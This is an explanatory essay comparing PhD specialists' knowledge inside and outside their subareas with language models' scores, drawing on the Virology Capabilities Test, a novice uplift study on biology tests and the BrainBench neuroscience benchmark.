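# How Narrow Expert Knowledge Is: PhD Specialists and Language Models Inside and Outside a Specialty

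## What is claimed, and what would show it

A PhD is the highest degree that universities award in most fields, and it marks its holder as an expert. Companies that build language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in prose) have started using it as a measure of what their models can do. When xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025, the company's founder, Elon Musk, called it "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). R&D World reports that he went further at the same event and called it better than PhD level "in every subject, no exceptions".

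A similar claim has been made about people. In *hopenope's shortform*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, the user hopenope complained that expert-level tests greatly overrate the range of their experts' knowledge. Hopenope wrote that someone with a doctorate in physics is probably at undergraduate level in the many parts of physics unrelated to their research, and that experts sometimes have gaps even within their specialty, since neurologists tend to forget the nerves that have no clinical importance. This is opinion, without data, and the replies differ. One view is that new physics graduates would often fail their own second-year examinations if they resat them unprepared, which makes "undergraduate level" a lower bar than it sounds. But a professional computer scientist felt that his advantage over recent graduates lay in knowing the introductory courses better than they did. If he is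 right, years of practice can maintain general training as well as displace it.

### What a doctorate certifies

The *Survey of Earned Doctorates* is an annual census of new research doctorates by the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. It defines a research doctorate as a degree that requires an original intellectual contribution, normally a dissertation, and is not mainly for practising a profession. It therefore excludes medical and law degrees. This matters here because some of the evidence on experts concerns physicians, whose training and examinations differ from those of a research biologist.

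British practice is much the same. The Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education's *Doctoral Degree Characteristics Statement* (2020) says that at least two examiners, normally including one from outside the university, judge the thesis and an oral defence of it. The national framework, as quoted in the UK Council for Graduate Education's *About Postgraduate Research*, requires the candidate to have created new knowledge good enough to "extend the forefront of the discipline". The QAA statement also lists what every doctoral graduate should be able to do, which includes finding and evaluating information, thinking critically, planning projects and working with colleagues. The list does not include factual knowledge of the whole discipline, and the closest item is "additional specialist knowledge within their discipline".

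American programmes usually test breadth. After one to three years of courses, many students sit a comprehensive examination that covers the field widely, and later an examination in their specialisation. So the typical American PhD holder once knew a good deal about neighbouring topics. The degree doesn't show how much of this they still know after ten years of work on something else, so that would have to be tested.

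The computer scientist Matt Might drew a well-known picture of how a PhD adds to human knowledge. A circle stands for everything humanity knows. Schooling fills in a small disc at the centre, a bachelor's degree adds a bulge on one side, and reading research papers stretches the bulge to the edge. Some years of pushing at one spot then make a tiny dent outward, which is the PhD. The picture fits well with the official definitions of what the degree adds, but it is not a measurement, and it doesn't show how much a PhD holder knows outside the specialty.

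Greenhalgh (2025), answering Musk on a personal blog, argued that a doctorate is not, and should not be, a benchmark for content knowledge, because it demonstrates a commitment to the process of producing knowledge. Official definitions of the doctorate support this view. One could therefore object that testing PhD holders on facts misses the point of the degree. By the same reasoning, a quiz score is no reason to question a specialist's degree or to call a model "PhD-level". The objection does not settle how far specialists' knowledge extends, which is a factual question.

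### Subareas, neighbours and distance

Disciplines have no official borders, but the categories that statisticians use give some idea of how narrow specialties are. For NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, people who earned doctorates in 2024 chose their field from a list of over 1,650, which the agency grouped into 309 detailed fields, 68 major fields and 16 broad ones. The list had only 334 entries in 2020 and grew because NCSES adopted a finer classification. American universities conferred 58,131 research doctorates in the academic year 2024, so even the finest categories averaged about 35 new doctorates each, every one with a different dissertation.

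A subarea is the part of a discipline in which a person works, such as one family of methods within virology. A neighbouring field is another subarea of the same discipline, where the person has general training but no research practice. Out-of-field means a different discipline, in which the person has no advanced training, such as organic chemistry for a historian. Fall-off is the difference between a person's accuracy in their own subarea and their accuracy in a neighbouring field or out-of-field. For example, a specialist who answers 70% of questions correctly in their own subarea and 50% in a neighbouring field has a fall-off of 20 percentage points.

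The size of any fall-off depends on where the tester draws the boundaries between subareas. If the subareas are too wide, a specialist's "own" questions will include many about neighbouring work. The own-subarea score then drops and the fall-off shrinks, even though the specialist's knowledge hasn't changed.

### Benchmarks and human baselines

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. The score is the share of questions where the answer given matches the key. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that keys often come from the benchmark's curators or from hired annotators, and that "human-level" typically means matching or exceeding human accuracy on the task. This definition does not specify which humans to compare against.

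A mathematical answer may have a proof, but answers about laboratory work often have nothing comparable, so the test's builders may use a consensus answer key, which is one that several experts have agreed on. This guards against one expert's mistakes, but a specialist who disagrees for good reasons is marked wrong.

Question format can greatly affect scores. A multiple-response question presents several true-or-false statements and counts as correct only if the answerer selects every true statement and no false one. If a question has five statements and a specialist judges each correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole question right is 0.8^5, or about 33%. With 90% on each statement, it is about 59%. Blind guessing gives one in 32, or about 3%. So a specialist who knows most of the material can get what looks like a failing score, and a 10-point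 difference in knowledge of single statements becomes a 26-point difference on the test. Anyone comparing scores or fall-offs between two benchmarks has to check the format of both.

Scores also depend on how a benchmark's builders chose the questions. For Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities, nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and the organisers rejected every one that a leading model of the time could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). Low scores for those models followed more or less from this design. So did similar scores across fields, because removing what the models know from every subject leaves their scores near zero in all of them.

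A human baseline is the score of a group of people on the same questions the model answers. Without one, a score of 60% is hard to interpret. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) wrote that machine learning had no standard framework for running the human half of such a comparison. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, later proposed a reporting standard, at first for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. It requires a developer who publishes an "expert" baseline to report how many people took part, their specific areas of expertise, how much time they had and what resources they could use. For full marks, the developer must also report how the organisers motivated them, since people who have too little time or no reason to try produce an artificially low baseline. Because these rules cover only what a developer discloses, a weak baseline would satisfy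 them if it were honestly described.

Under the standard, developers should disclose whether people answered only questions that matched their expertise. In a matched baseline, each person answers only questions from their own subarea. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* used a matched baseline for its virology test, with a subset of questions tailored to each virologist. The alternative is to give everyone the whole test or a random part of it, so that most people see mostly questions from outside their subarea. Both kinds of result can appear in a headline as "expert performance".

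### Three claims in one

The popular view that experts are narrow and models are broad contains three claims, which can be true or false separately:

1. The low-score claim: specialists get many questions wrong even in their own subarea.
2. The fall-off claim: specialists do much worse in neighbouring fields than in their own subarea.
3. The breadth claim: models do not lose accuracy in this way from one field to another.

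A matched baseline is enough to test the low-score claim, provided that the answer key is sound and the people had decent conditions. It needs only questions from within each person's specialty. Calling a score "low" still requires a standard of comparison. A perfect score is a poor standard, given the arithmetic of multiple-response questions. The rate at which equally qualified specialists agree with one another, or a model's score on the same questions, is a more informative one.

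Testing the fall-off claim requires scores from the same people at two or more distances from their specialty. A matched baseline has no bearing on the claim because it tests people only within their own specialty. Comparing virologists' scores in virology with chemists' scores in chemistry would not help either.

Even when the same people are tested on both their own subarea and a neighbouring one, they may score lower on the neighbouring questions because those questions are harder. Testing specialists from both subareas on both sets of questions corrects for this. Suppose that specialists in subarea A score 70% on A's questions and 40% on B's, while specialists in B score 50% on B's questions and 30% on A's. Scores fall by 30 points outside the specialty for the first group and by 20 for the second, an average of 25. Each set of questions is inside the specialty for one group and outside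 it for the other, so its difficulty cancels out of the average.

An easier design gives the same questions to insiders and outsiders. But it compares different people, so an unusually able group of insiders would look like a fall-off in knowledge outside the specialty. Internet access probably helps people more in an unfamiliar field than in their own, so allowing it would make the fall-off smaller.

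Testing the breadth claim requires the model's accuracy in each field, not just its average, because breadth depends on how little accuracy varies between fields, not how high it is. A model that scores 95% in half the fields and 45% in the rest has a higher average than one that scores 30% in every field, but it is much less broad. Question difficulty is a problem here too, since a model could score lower in chemistry than in history only because the chemists wrote harder questions. A matched baseline in each field provides some check on that.

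### An invented field with ten subareas

An example with invented figures shows how much the result depends on what is compared. A field has ten equally sized subareas, with one specialist in each. Every specialist scores 70% in their own subarea and 30% in each of the other nine, so each scores (70 + 9 × 30) / 10 = 34% on a test of the whole field. A model scores 55% in every subarea, and so 55% overall.

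Specialists can also be tested as a panel whose members together cover the field, with each answering the questions in their own subarea. The panel of ten scores 70% on the whole test.

| Who answers | Which questions | People | Model | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | The whole field | 34% | 55% | Model, by 21 points |
| One specialist | Own subarea only | 70% | 55% | Specialist, by 15 points |
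| One specialist | A neighbouring field | 30% | 55% | Model, by 25 points |
| Panel of ten | The whole field | 70% | 55% | Panel, by 15 points |

"The model beats the experts" is true of the first and third rows and false of the other two, although nobody's knowledge changes between rows. The first and last rows involve the same ten people and the same test. The experts score 34% when the tester averages their ten complete answer sheets, and 70% when each question goes to the person who works on that topic, assuming somebody knows who that is.

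If a field has k subareas of equal size, a specialist's score on the whole field equals their score outside their own subarea plus 1/k of the difference between their scores inside and outside it. Here that is 30 + 40/10 = 34%. A model that scores between 34% and 70% in every subarea will therefore outscore each specialist on the whole field but score lower than each one in that specialist's own subarea. As k grows, the specialist's own subarea contributes less to the overall score. With 100 subareas the overall score would be 30.4%, so a broad examination of one specialist measures almost only what they know about other people's work. It also leaves out the practical reasons scientists have to specialise.

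In this field the fall-off claim holds (40 points), the breadth claim holds perfectly, and the low-score claim is doubtful at best. If the specialists' score in their own subareas were 45% and nothing else changed, each specialist would score 31.5% on the whole field, the panel would score 45%, and the model would be ahead in every row of the table. Whether a broad model beats a panel therefore depends on how well specialists do in their own subareas, and a large fall-off alone is not enough to tell.

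If the 70% is restored and the model instead scores 90% in five subareas and 20% in the other five, its average is still 55%, and it still beats every specialist on the whole test. But it now outscores five of the specialists in their own subareas, and in the other five subareas it does worse than a specialist from a neighboring subarea.

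## Virologists tested on questions from their own subareas

In the invented field, the panel beat the model when the specialists scored 70% in their own subareas and lost when they scored 45%. The Virology Capabilities Test provides a real figure of this kind. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, published the test with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025 and reports that virologists correctly answered an average of 22.1% of questions in their own subareas. OpenAI's language model o3, released the same month, scored 43.8% on the whole test.

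This appears to be strong support for the low-score claim, but that depends on how SecureBio built and scored the test, and on why the virologists gave so many wrong answers.

### Writing and screening the questions

The test is about troubleshooting experiments. Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the test, described the typical question to Chow for the TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. A researcher describes an experiment, including its conditions and duration, reports what went wrong, and asks for the most likely problem. SecureBio chose this form because ordinary exams test academic facts, whereas much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge that colleagues share in meetings and corridors, and little of it reaches textbooks.

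The questions cover virology methods that could be used for harmful as well as beneficial research, and closely related methods. SecureBio left out a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. It also left out the general methods of molecular and cell biology, so virologists can't raise their scores with easy questions on material that every life scientist learns.

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research, and just under six on average, to write the questions. It found some by email and many at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. These 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. (AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary that appeared in the week of publication, gives the number of experts as 57.) Other experts then reviewed and edited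 each question, and neither writers nor reviewers knew who the others were. Non-experts then tried the questions with web search, and SecureBio discarded those they could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

SecureBio screened its questions against untrained people, whereas Humanity's Last Exam screened against models, so SecureBio's screening did not lower the models' scores. But it probably made the test harder for virologists, because a specialist would usually get right any question that a layperson can answer with a search engine. The virologists' 22.1% is therefore a score on the hard part of their specialty, not the share of everyday laboratory problems they can solve.

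### The expert baseline

SecureBio asked the virologists in the baseline to declare their areas of expertise and gave each a subset of questions matched to those areas. The aim was to test people on methods they "consider among their top competencies" rather than virology in general. According to AI Frontiers, nobody received a question they had helped write or review.

According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the experts in this and similar tests had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a short summary of the results, also states that they could use the internet. The participants probably followed the rule against language models, because when SecureBio later asked some of them whether they used such models in their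 work, all of them said no.

This is a fairly careful matched baseline, in which virologists answered questions only from their own subareas. Like any matched baseline, it cannot show whether accuracy drops outside a specialty, so the 22.1% figure is not evidence that experts fail there.

Virologists' low scores in their own subareas also limit how far their scores can drop outside them. Novices with web access but no language model scored 5.1% in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. A virologist who knew no more than those novices about a neighbouring subarea would drop about 17 points, from about 22% to about 5%. On an easier test, the same loss of knowledge might produce a much larger drop.

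### The results of 2025

The two headline numbers come from different sets of questions, because o3 answered all 322 while each virologist answered a personal subset. SecureBio therefore compared each virologist's score with the model's score on the same subset, and o3 outscored 94% of them. By this measure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.6% on the test, reached the 81st percentile of the virologists. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33.6%, reached the 75th.

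These percentiles also show that the virologists' scores varied widely around their average of 22.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.5 times as high as the average virologist, but about a quarter of the virologists did at least as well as the model on their own questions, and about one in seventeen did at least as well as o3. Some of that variation must be luck, because a score on a short subset of questions is noisy.

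Chow wrote that virtually every model outperformed PhD-level virologists, which is a little too strong. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts, a result that Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk for SecureBio, describes as matching the median virologist in a "narrow area of expertise". The first model to pass the median was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024. It predates "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so the models' lead over the virologists did not begin with that technique.

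The virologists answered questions from different subareas, so a model could outscore 94% of them only by doing reasonably well in most of those subareas. This is some evidence of broad knowledge, though only within virology.

All of these scores are for written answers to a single prompt, which Cai lists as a limitation because real troubleshooting goes back and forth. Good written answers also don't guarantee results in the laboratory. In a physical-laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), access to models did not help novices complete the main sequence of tasks.

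### What 22% means when one mistake fails the question

The virologists and the models answered multiple-response questions with four to ten statements each. If a test-taker judges the n statements of a question independently, their score is their accuracy per statement to the power n, so the nth root of the score roughly estimates that accuracy. For illustration, if every question had six statements, a score of 22% would correspond to about 78% accuracy per statement, a score of 44% would correspond to about 87%, and guessing would score 1.6%. The table repeats the calculation for the shortest and longest questions.

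| Statements per question | Score from guessing | Accuracy per statement behind 22.1% | Accuracy per statement behind 43.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 69% | 81% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 78% | 87% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 86% | 92% |

By this estimate, o3 gets twice as many questions right as the average virologist, with an advantage of about 6 to 13 percentage points on a single statement. Experts who fail four questions in five can be misjudging roughly one statement in five, so the two error rates give very different impressions of what a virologist knows.

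The assumption of independence is doubtful, however. A virologist who recognises the problem will tend to judge every statement correctly, and one who misreads it will get several wrong at once. With six statements per question, the published score of 22.1% is compatible with two extremes. If virologists knew about a fifth of the questions perfectly and guessed blindly on the rest, they would have only 60% of the statements right. If they got just one statement wrong on every failed question, they would have 87% right.

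Zhang and colleagues measured their novices' partial correctness by edit distance, the number of selections a person would have to add or remove to match the key. Edit distances for the virologists would show whether their answers were mostly close to the key or mostly far from it.

Experts' scores may depend heavily on a test's format. AI Frontiers gives an average expert score of 79% on ProtocolQA, which also asks about troubleshooting laboratory protocols. ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a collection of tests in which the answerer picks one option per question. Because different people answered different questions, the gap between 79% and 22% does not measure the effect of the format, but it does show that biologists' scores on troubleshooting questions can differ widely between tests.

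### Scores of newer models

Models have improved on the test since o3. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a score of about 54% without Codex, OpenAI's software for running a model as an agent with tools. With six statements per question, that score corresponds to about 90% accuracy on each statement.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for a revised version of the test, dated July 24, 2026, which has 279 questions instead of 322. The report gives no reason for the reduction. Reflection AI, which develops language models, tested its own model, Beam, and twelve other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on only the 107 text-only questions. It ran each model three times, without tools. The table lists some of these scores beside the original ones.

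| Who answered | Score | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 22.1% | Own subareas, 2025 version |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 2025 version |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 2025 version |
| o3 | 43.8% | 2025 version |
| Virologists | 21.1% | Text-only, 2026 version |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | Text-only, 2026 version |
| Beam | 52% | Text-only, 2026 version |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | Text-only, 2026 version |
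| Inkling 1T | 55.5% | Text-only, 2026 version |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.4% | Text-only, 2026 version |

The upper and lower halves of the table are not strictly comparable, since a model that reads images poorly would score higher when they are left out. The virologists scored almost the same in both halves, so the images do not seem to have lowered their score.

Developers train some commercial models to decline questions that look dangerous. If an evaluator counts these refusals as wrong answers, the score understates what the model could have answered. In a separate pre-release evaluation, SecureBio noted that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two related biology tests. In the same evaluation, the unreleased model under test beat every other model that SecureBio had tried on the virology questions.

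### Why the virologists scored so low

SecureBio's explanation is that each correct answer is a consensus among a few virologists, so the test measures how well one person can identify what several others agree on. No individual fully shares the consensus, and because scoring is all-or-nothing, a person who departs from it once fails the question. SecureBio thinks models have an advantage because their training text contains the opinions of many specialists, scattered across papers, patents and online forums, which makes a model's answer somewhat like the result of a poll.

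Pooling answers could raise the virologists' scores a lot. Suppose a question has six statements and each virologist judges any one of them correctly 78% of the time. A virologist working alone would get all six right on between 22% and 23% of questions. If three virologists vote on each statement, the majority is right about 88% of the time, which gives 45% of whole questions, about the same as o3's score. Five voters would reach 63%. This assumes that the virologists' mistakes are independent, which is generous, because people who learned from the same textbooks and supervisors will share some errors that a vote cannot remove. Still, pooling the answers of a few ordinary specialists might be enough to close a gap with o3 that looks like a difference in kind.

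The consensus explanation does not establish whether virologists who depart from the answer key are wrong. They may be making mistakes that colleagues would correct, in which case the low score does reflect small gaps in every virologist's knowledge. But laboratories also differ in their materials and habits, and a remedy that works in one may fail in another. A virologist can therefore lose the mark for an answer that holds in their own laboratory, while a model can gain it just by having absorbed the majority view. SecureBio's results do not separate these cases. Asking the dissenting virologists for their reasons and running some of the disputed experiments would help.

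The virologists in the baseline worked alone with a web browser and could not consult colleagues. That is the right comparison for some purposes, but it is not how virologists say they solve such problems. The SecureBio virologist who wrote the organisation's account of the test recalls that troubleshooting during a PhD often meant asking several colleagues, some of whom had used a technique for up to twenty years.

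Limited time may also have lowered the scores, since fifteen minutes is not long to study an unfamiliar experiment, search the literature and judge up to ten statements. But the novices who scored 5.1% had up to an hour and a half per question, so time alone does not produce right answers. Extra time would presumably help virologists more because they know what to look for, but measuring how much would require repeating the baseline with longer sittings.

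The virologists' score may be lower because some questions fell outside their real subareas. People may claim competence in a method they last used years ago, or name an area so wide that much of it belongs to neighbouring fields. Suppose virologists did no better than novices on those questions. Then about 56% of the questions in the average subset would have to fall outside their real subareas for their score within them to equal o3's 43.8%. So large a share is hard to believe, because the virologists chose the areas themselves.

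Some of the participants may not have had a doctorate. Chow calls them "PhD-level virologists", but SecureBio's stated minimum for the virologists it recruited to write questions was one year of graduate research. The experts in the baseline seem to have come at least partly from that group, since otherwise there would have been little need to make sure that nobody received their own questions. A second-year doctoral student can be a specialist in one method and still have seen few of the ways it goes wrong. The average of nearly six years' experience suggests that most of the group were near the end of a doctorate or past it, so the headline is probably inexact but not wrong. Scores broken down by years of experience would settle this.

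The answer key may also contain errors. SecureBio reports a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and it asks how to measure progress on topics where expert knowledge "stops being a reliable yardstick". An informed virologist would lose marks where the key is wrong, but a model usually would too, so a model's score gives a rough limit on the effect. On the text-only questions of 2026, GLM-5.2 matched the key 56.4% of the time and the virologists 21.1%. Suppose the key was wrong every time GLM-5.2 disagreed with it, and all of the virologists' correct answers were on the remaining questions. The virologists would then have scored about 37% on those questions, which is still low.

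This limit does not hold if the models repeat the answer key's mistakes, as they might where an error is common in the literature. They are less likely to have memorised the key, because Zhang and colleagues withheld the test's answers even from the researchers who collected their human data. By contrast, some participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted in full online.

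The remaining explanation is real gaps in knowledge, as hopenope alleged on LessWrong, and such gaps are plausible in this field. Donoughe told Chow that some of the material is "socially passed down from more experienced colleagues", and knowledge passed down this way doesn't reach every laboratory. A virologist can also use a method for years under one set of conditions and never see the failure that a question describes.

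SecureBio has two related tests, one on molecular biology and the other on laboratory work with human pathogens. Both use the multiple-response format, and Reflection AI states that the experts answered subsets matched to their expertise. Zhang and colleagues report average expert scores of 32.5% on the first test and 31.0% on the second. Low scores inside a specialty are therefore not limited to the virology questions. But the same organisation built all three tests to similar rules, so whatever lowers scores on one may also lower them on the others.

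On SecureBio's World-Class Biology test, people and models write free answers that graders check against a rubric. Reflection AI reports that 14% is above the average score for PhD-level biologists on this test, so low expert scores do not depend on the multiple-response format. A strict rubric can also lower scores, though, and Reflection AI does not say that the biologists were tested on their own specialties.

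The evidence supports a moderate form of the low-score claim. Specialists working alone under a time limit fail most hard questions about their own methods when a single error makes the whole answer wrong, and current models fail fewer. Given the limits worked out above, misjudged subareas or a faulty answer key are unlikely to explain the whole difference. It is still unclear how much of the difference is ignorance and how much is reasonable disagreement among virologists. This affects what a higher model score means, because a model would get the same score whether it knew more virology than the specialist or was better at predicting what virologists will agree on.

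## The same questions put to people inside and outside the field

A score of 22% looks less poor next to the scores of people with little or no laboratory experience. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported how ten such people scored on SecureBio's biology tests. Most of the researchers work at SecureBio or at Scale AI, a company that evaluates language models and supplies data for training them. They wanted to find out how much language models help novices, but SecureBio already had specialists' scores on the same tests, so the study also compares insiders with outsiders.

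### Ten novices and three biology tests

Most of the ten novices had studied subjects such as English, film, sociology or psychology. Most were staff who earned an hourly wage, with no bonus for correct answers. Each novice alternated between two conditions from one task to the next, so differences in ability among them largely cancel out. In the control condition, they could search the web but not use language models, and they had to avoid the AI summaries that Google puts above its results. In the other condition, they could also consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

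The novices worked on 60 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test and 40 from each of SecureBio's two related tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory work with human pathogens, such as cell culture and contamination control. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers common laboratory techniques and what to do when they fail. Novices had up to 90 minutes per question, recorded their best guess every 30 minutes and could stop once they stopped making progress.

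| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | 43.8% (o3, whole test) |
| Human Pathogen | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology | below 25.3% | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best model) |

The o3 score comes from SecureBio (2025), and the rest of the table is based on Zhang and colleagues. They report that novices did better with models than without on every test except one long virology exercise, so the internet-only score in molecular biology must be below 25.3%.

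Experts therefore scored about 17 points higher than internet-only novices in virology, about 21 points higher on the pathogen test, and at least 7 points higher in molecular biology. All three expert scores come from matched baselines, so the comparison is between specialists in their own subareas and people with hardly any biology training. Reflection AI says that scores of 31% on the pathogen test and 33% on the molecular biology test exceed the median expert's, whereas Zhang and colleagues give almost the same figures as averages.

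The novices' scores are based on few answers. If one novice answered each of the 60 virology questions in the control condition, a score of 5.1% is about three correct answers. The 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for luck in a sample of that size) is then roughly 2% to 14%. For the 40 pathogen questions, it is about 4% to 24%. Both ranges should probably be somewhat wider, because only ten people supplied all the answers, but they end below the experts' scores.

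SecureBio screened the questions against non-experts who had a search engine, so the low scores of a later group of such people are partly a result of the design. The screening probably widened the gap between specialists and outsiders in virology. The gap would probably be smaller on a random sample of questions from everyday virology, because an outsider could look up many of the answers. Motivation may also have mattered, as the novices earned the same whether or not they answered correctly.

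Other conditions favoured the novices. They had at least three times as long per question as the experts, and one of them mentioned past laboratory work in the notes on another test. The extra time seems to have helped them little. Zhang and colleagues found that scores in the control condition hardly changed between checkpoints, while scores with models rose on most tests.

The novices' notes suggest that searching didn't help much because they knew too little to use what they found. One wrote that the available sources were "far too complex for me to understand" and that eliminating answers was easier. Another described sifting through papers without the background to tell where the problem probably lay. The novices also judged their own answers poorly. Across all the tests in the study, internet-only participants who said they were 100% confident were right only about 35% of the time.

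The long virology exercise suggests how outsiders perform when they are given the right source. Its participants were a different group, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, and the organisers gave each of them the research paper the exercise was based on. Participants without models scored 58.2% and those with models 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues think that giving participants the paper turned the exercise from a literature search into a test of reading. If so, part of a specialist's advantage is knowing what to read. Because the graders gave partial credit, these scores are not comparable with those on the three multiple-response tests.

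Specialists scored well above outsiders even on tests where the specialists got most of the questions wrong. This limits the low-score claim, since a virologist who scored 22% has knowledge that an hour and a half of searching did not replace. The fall-off claim depends on how someone from a neighbouring field would do, which the study doesn't show. An immunologist who took the virology test might score 20% or 7%.

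### What the novices gained from models

With models, the novices overtook the experts in virology and on the pathogen test, even though they had started far behind. Someone with no training in a field can therefore now sometimes produce better written answers than a specialist who works without a model. The experts were not allowed to use models, so the study does not show whether they would have regained their lead with them.

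In molecular biology, the experts stayed 7 points ahead of the novices who could consult models. The best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score, so a lack of knowledge in the models does not explain the gap. The novices lost many correct answers between consulting a model and giving their own answer.

Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Most participants with model access tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure at some point which model to believe. In one virology task, a novice noticed that using water in a procedure was acceptable according to Claude, while Gemini's answer explained why it might make the cells come loose. A virologist could probably settle such a conflict from experience, but the novice had to look for outside evidence, because an outsider can get a specialist's answer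 from a model without knowing enough to recognise it.

Newer models have moved further ahead of the unaided experts. Reflection AI took the 13 open-weight models it had tested in virology and ran them on the current versions of the other two tests. They scored 48.3% to 61% on the pathogen test and 43.2% to 59.3% in molecular biology, so even the lowest score on each test was more than 10 points above the expert figure.

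### Neuroscientists predicting one another's results

The next study is closer to the comparison needed to test the fall-off claim, because everyone in it worked in the same discipline. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test called BrainBench from the abstracts (opening summaries) of papers that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each abstract, they wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a substantially different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. Test-takers had to pick the real abstract, so guessing gives 50%.

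Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and an email newsletter, and kept 171 after checks for attention and cheating. The largest groups were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, and the average participant had ten years' experience in neuroscience. Each participant saw nine test items, six written by neuroscientists and three by the language model GPT-4. The main results use only the 200 items written by neuroscientists. The researchers assigned items at random, without regard to specialty, but after each choice participants rated their own expertise on that item from 1 to 100.

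The neuroscientists chose correctly 63.4% of the time. Answers in the top fifth by self-rated expertise were right 66.2% of the time, a gain of only 2.8 points.

Fifteen language models from 2022 and 2023 averaged 81.4% on the same items. Luo and colleagues did not ask the models any questions. They calculated each model's perplexity for the two versions, which measures how badly the model predicts a text word by word, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as its choice. For a text of t words (strictly tokens, which are words or pieces of words), the formula is

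perplexity = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(word i, given the words before it) )

where p is the probability that the model assigned to the word that actually came next. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely words. Checks for memorisation found no sign that the models had seen the test abstracts in training.

Every model beat the neuroscientists' average in each of the five branches of neuroscience that the journal covers, from molecules to behaviour. The models' margin over a specialist is less certain, because few of the items each participant answered can have come from their own subarea.

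### Why self-rated expertise made so little difference

People who know a topic well were right 66% of the time, and the average neuroscientist 63%. Accuracy may therefore drop only slightly when neuroscientists leave the topics they know well for others in their field, but the data are also compatible with a considerable drop.

The average of 63.4% includes the top fifth. The other four fifths averaged about 62.7%, which is 3.5 points below the top fifth. The comparison uses 1,011 answers, about 200 of them in the top fifth, so a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +11 points. Expertise may have made no difference, or it may have added more than ten points.

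Guessing also makes the difference look smaller. If people either know which version is real or guess at random, a score of 62.7% means they knew about 25% of the answers, and a score of 66.2% means they knew about 32%. On this simple model, the more expert group knew the answer about a quarter more often than the rest, although it scored only 3.5 points higher.

The ranking by expertise may also fail to identify people who know an item's topic well. Luo and colleagues describe the top fifth as people with the highest self-reported expertise "for that test item", and about five people saw each of the 200 items. If the ranking was within items, the top fifth consists of roughly one person per item, the one who reported the most expertise among five neuroscientists who received it more or less at random. If an abstract about synapses in the fruit fly went to five people who study human memory,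 one of them would still be in the top fifth.

If few people in the group were real specialists, the group's score could hide a large fall-off. Suppose only one in three of the top answers came from someone who worked on the topic, and the other two thirds were right 62.7% of the time, like everyone else. For the group to reach 66.2%, the real specialists would have to score about 73%, a fall-off of more than 10 points. The one-third share is invented, but it is not obviously too low given random assignment.

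People may also misjudge their expertise, which would have the same effect. The neuroscientists were better at judging how likely they were to be right. In a supplement to the preprint, Luo and colleagues fitted a curve that relates a participant's confidence, on the scale from 1 to 100, to the chance of a correct answer:

chance of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.02 + 0.01 × confidence)))

This gives about 51% at the bottom of the scale, which is no better than guessing, and about 73% at the top. The published coefficients are rounded, so the top figure could be from 63% to 82%. Confidence therefore probably distinguishes good answers from bad ones better than self-rated expertise does.

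A follow-up study, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025), combined neuroscientists' answers with those of three models on the 100 items that GPT-4 had written. Adding a human improved every team of models, although the models were better than the humans on average. When the researchers ignored how confident each team member was, teams with a human no longer had a reliable advantage. The neuroscientists evidently knew some things that the models missed, and had a fair idea of when they knew them. If knowledge is this patchy, it may depend more on the item than on the topic, and a rating of expertise in the topic would then be a poor predictor of whether someone knows the answer to a given item.

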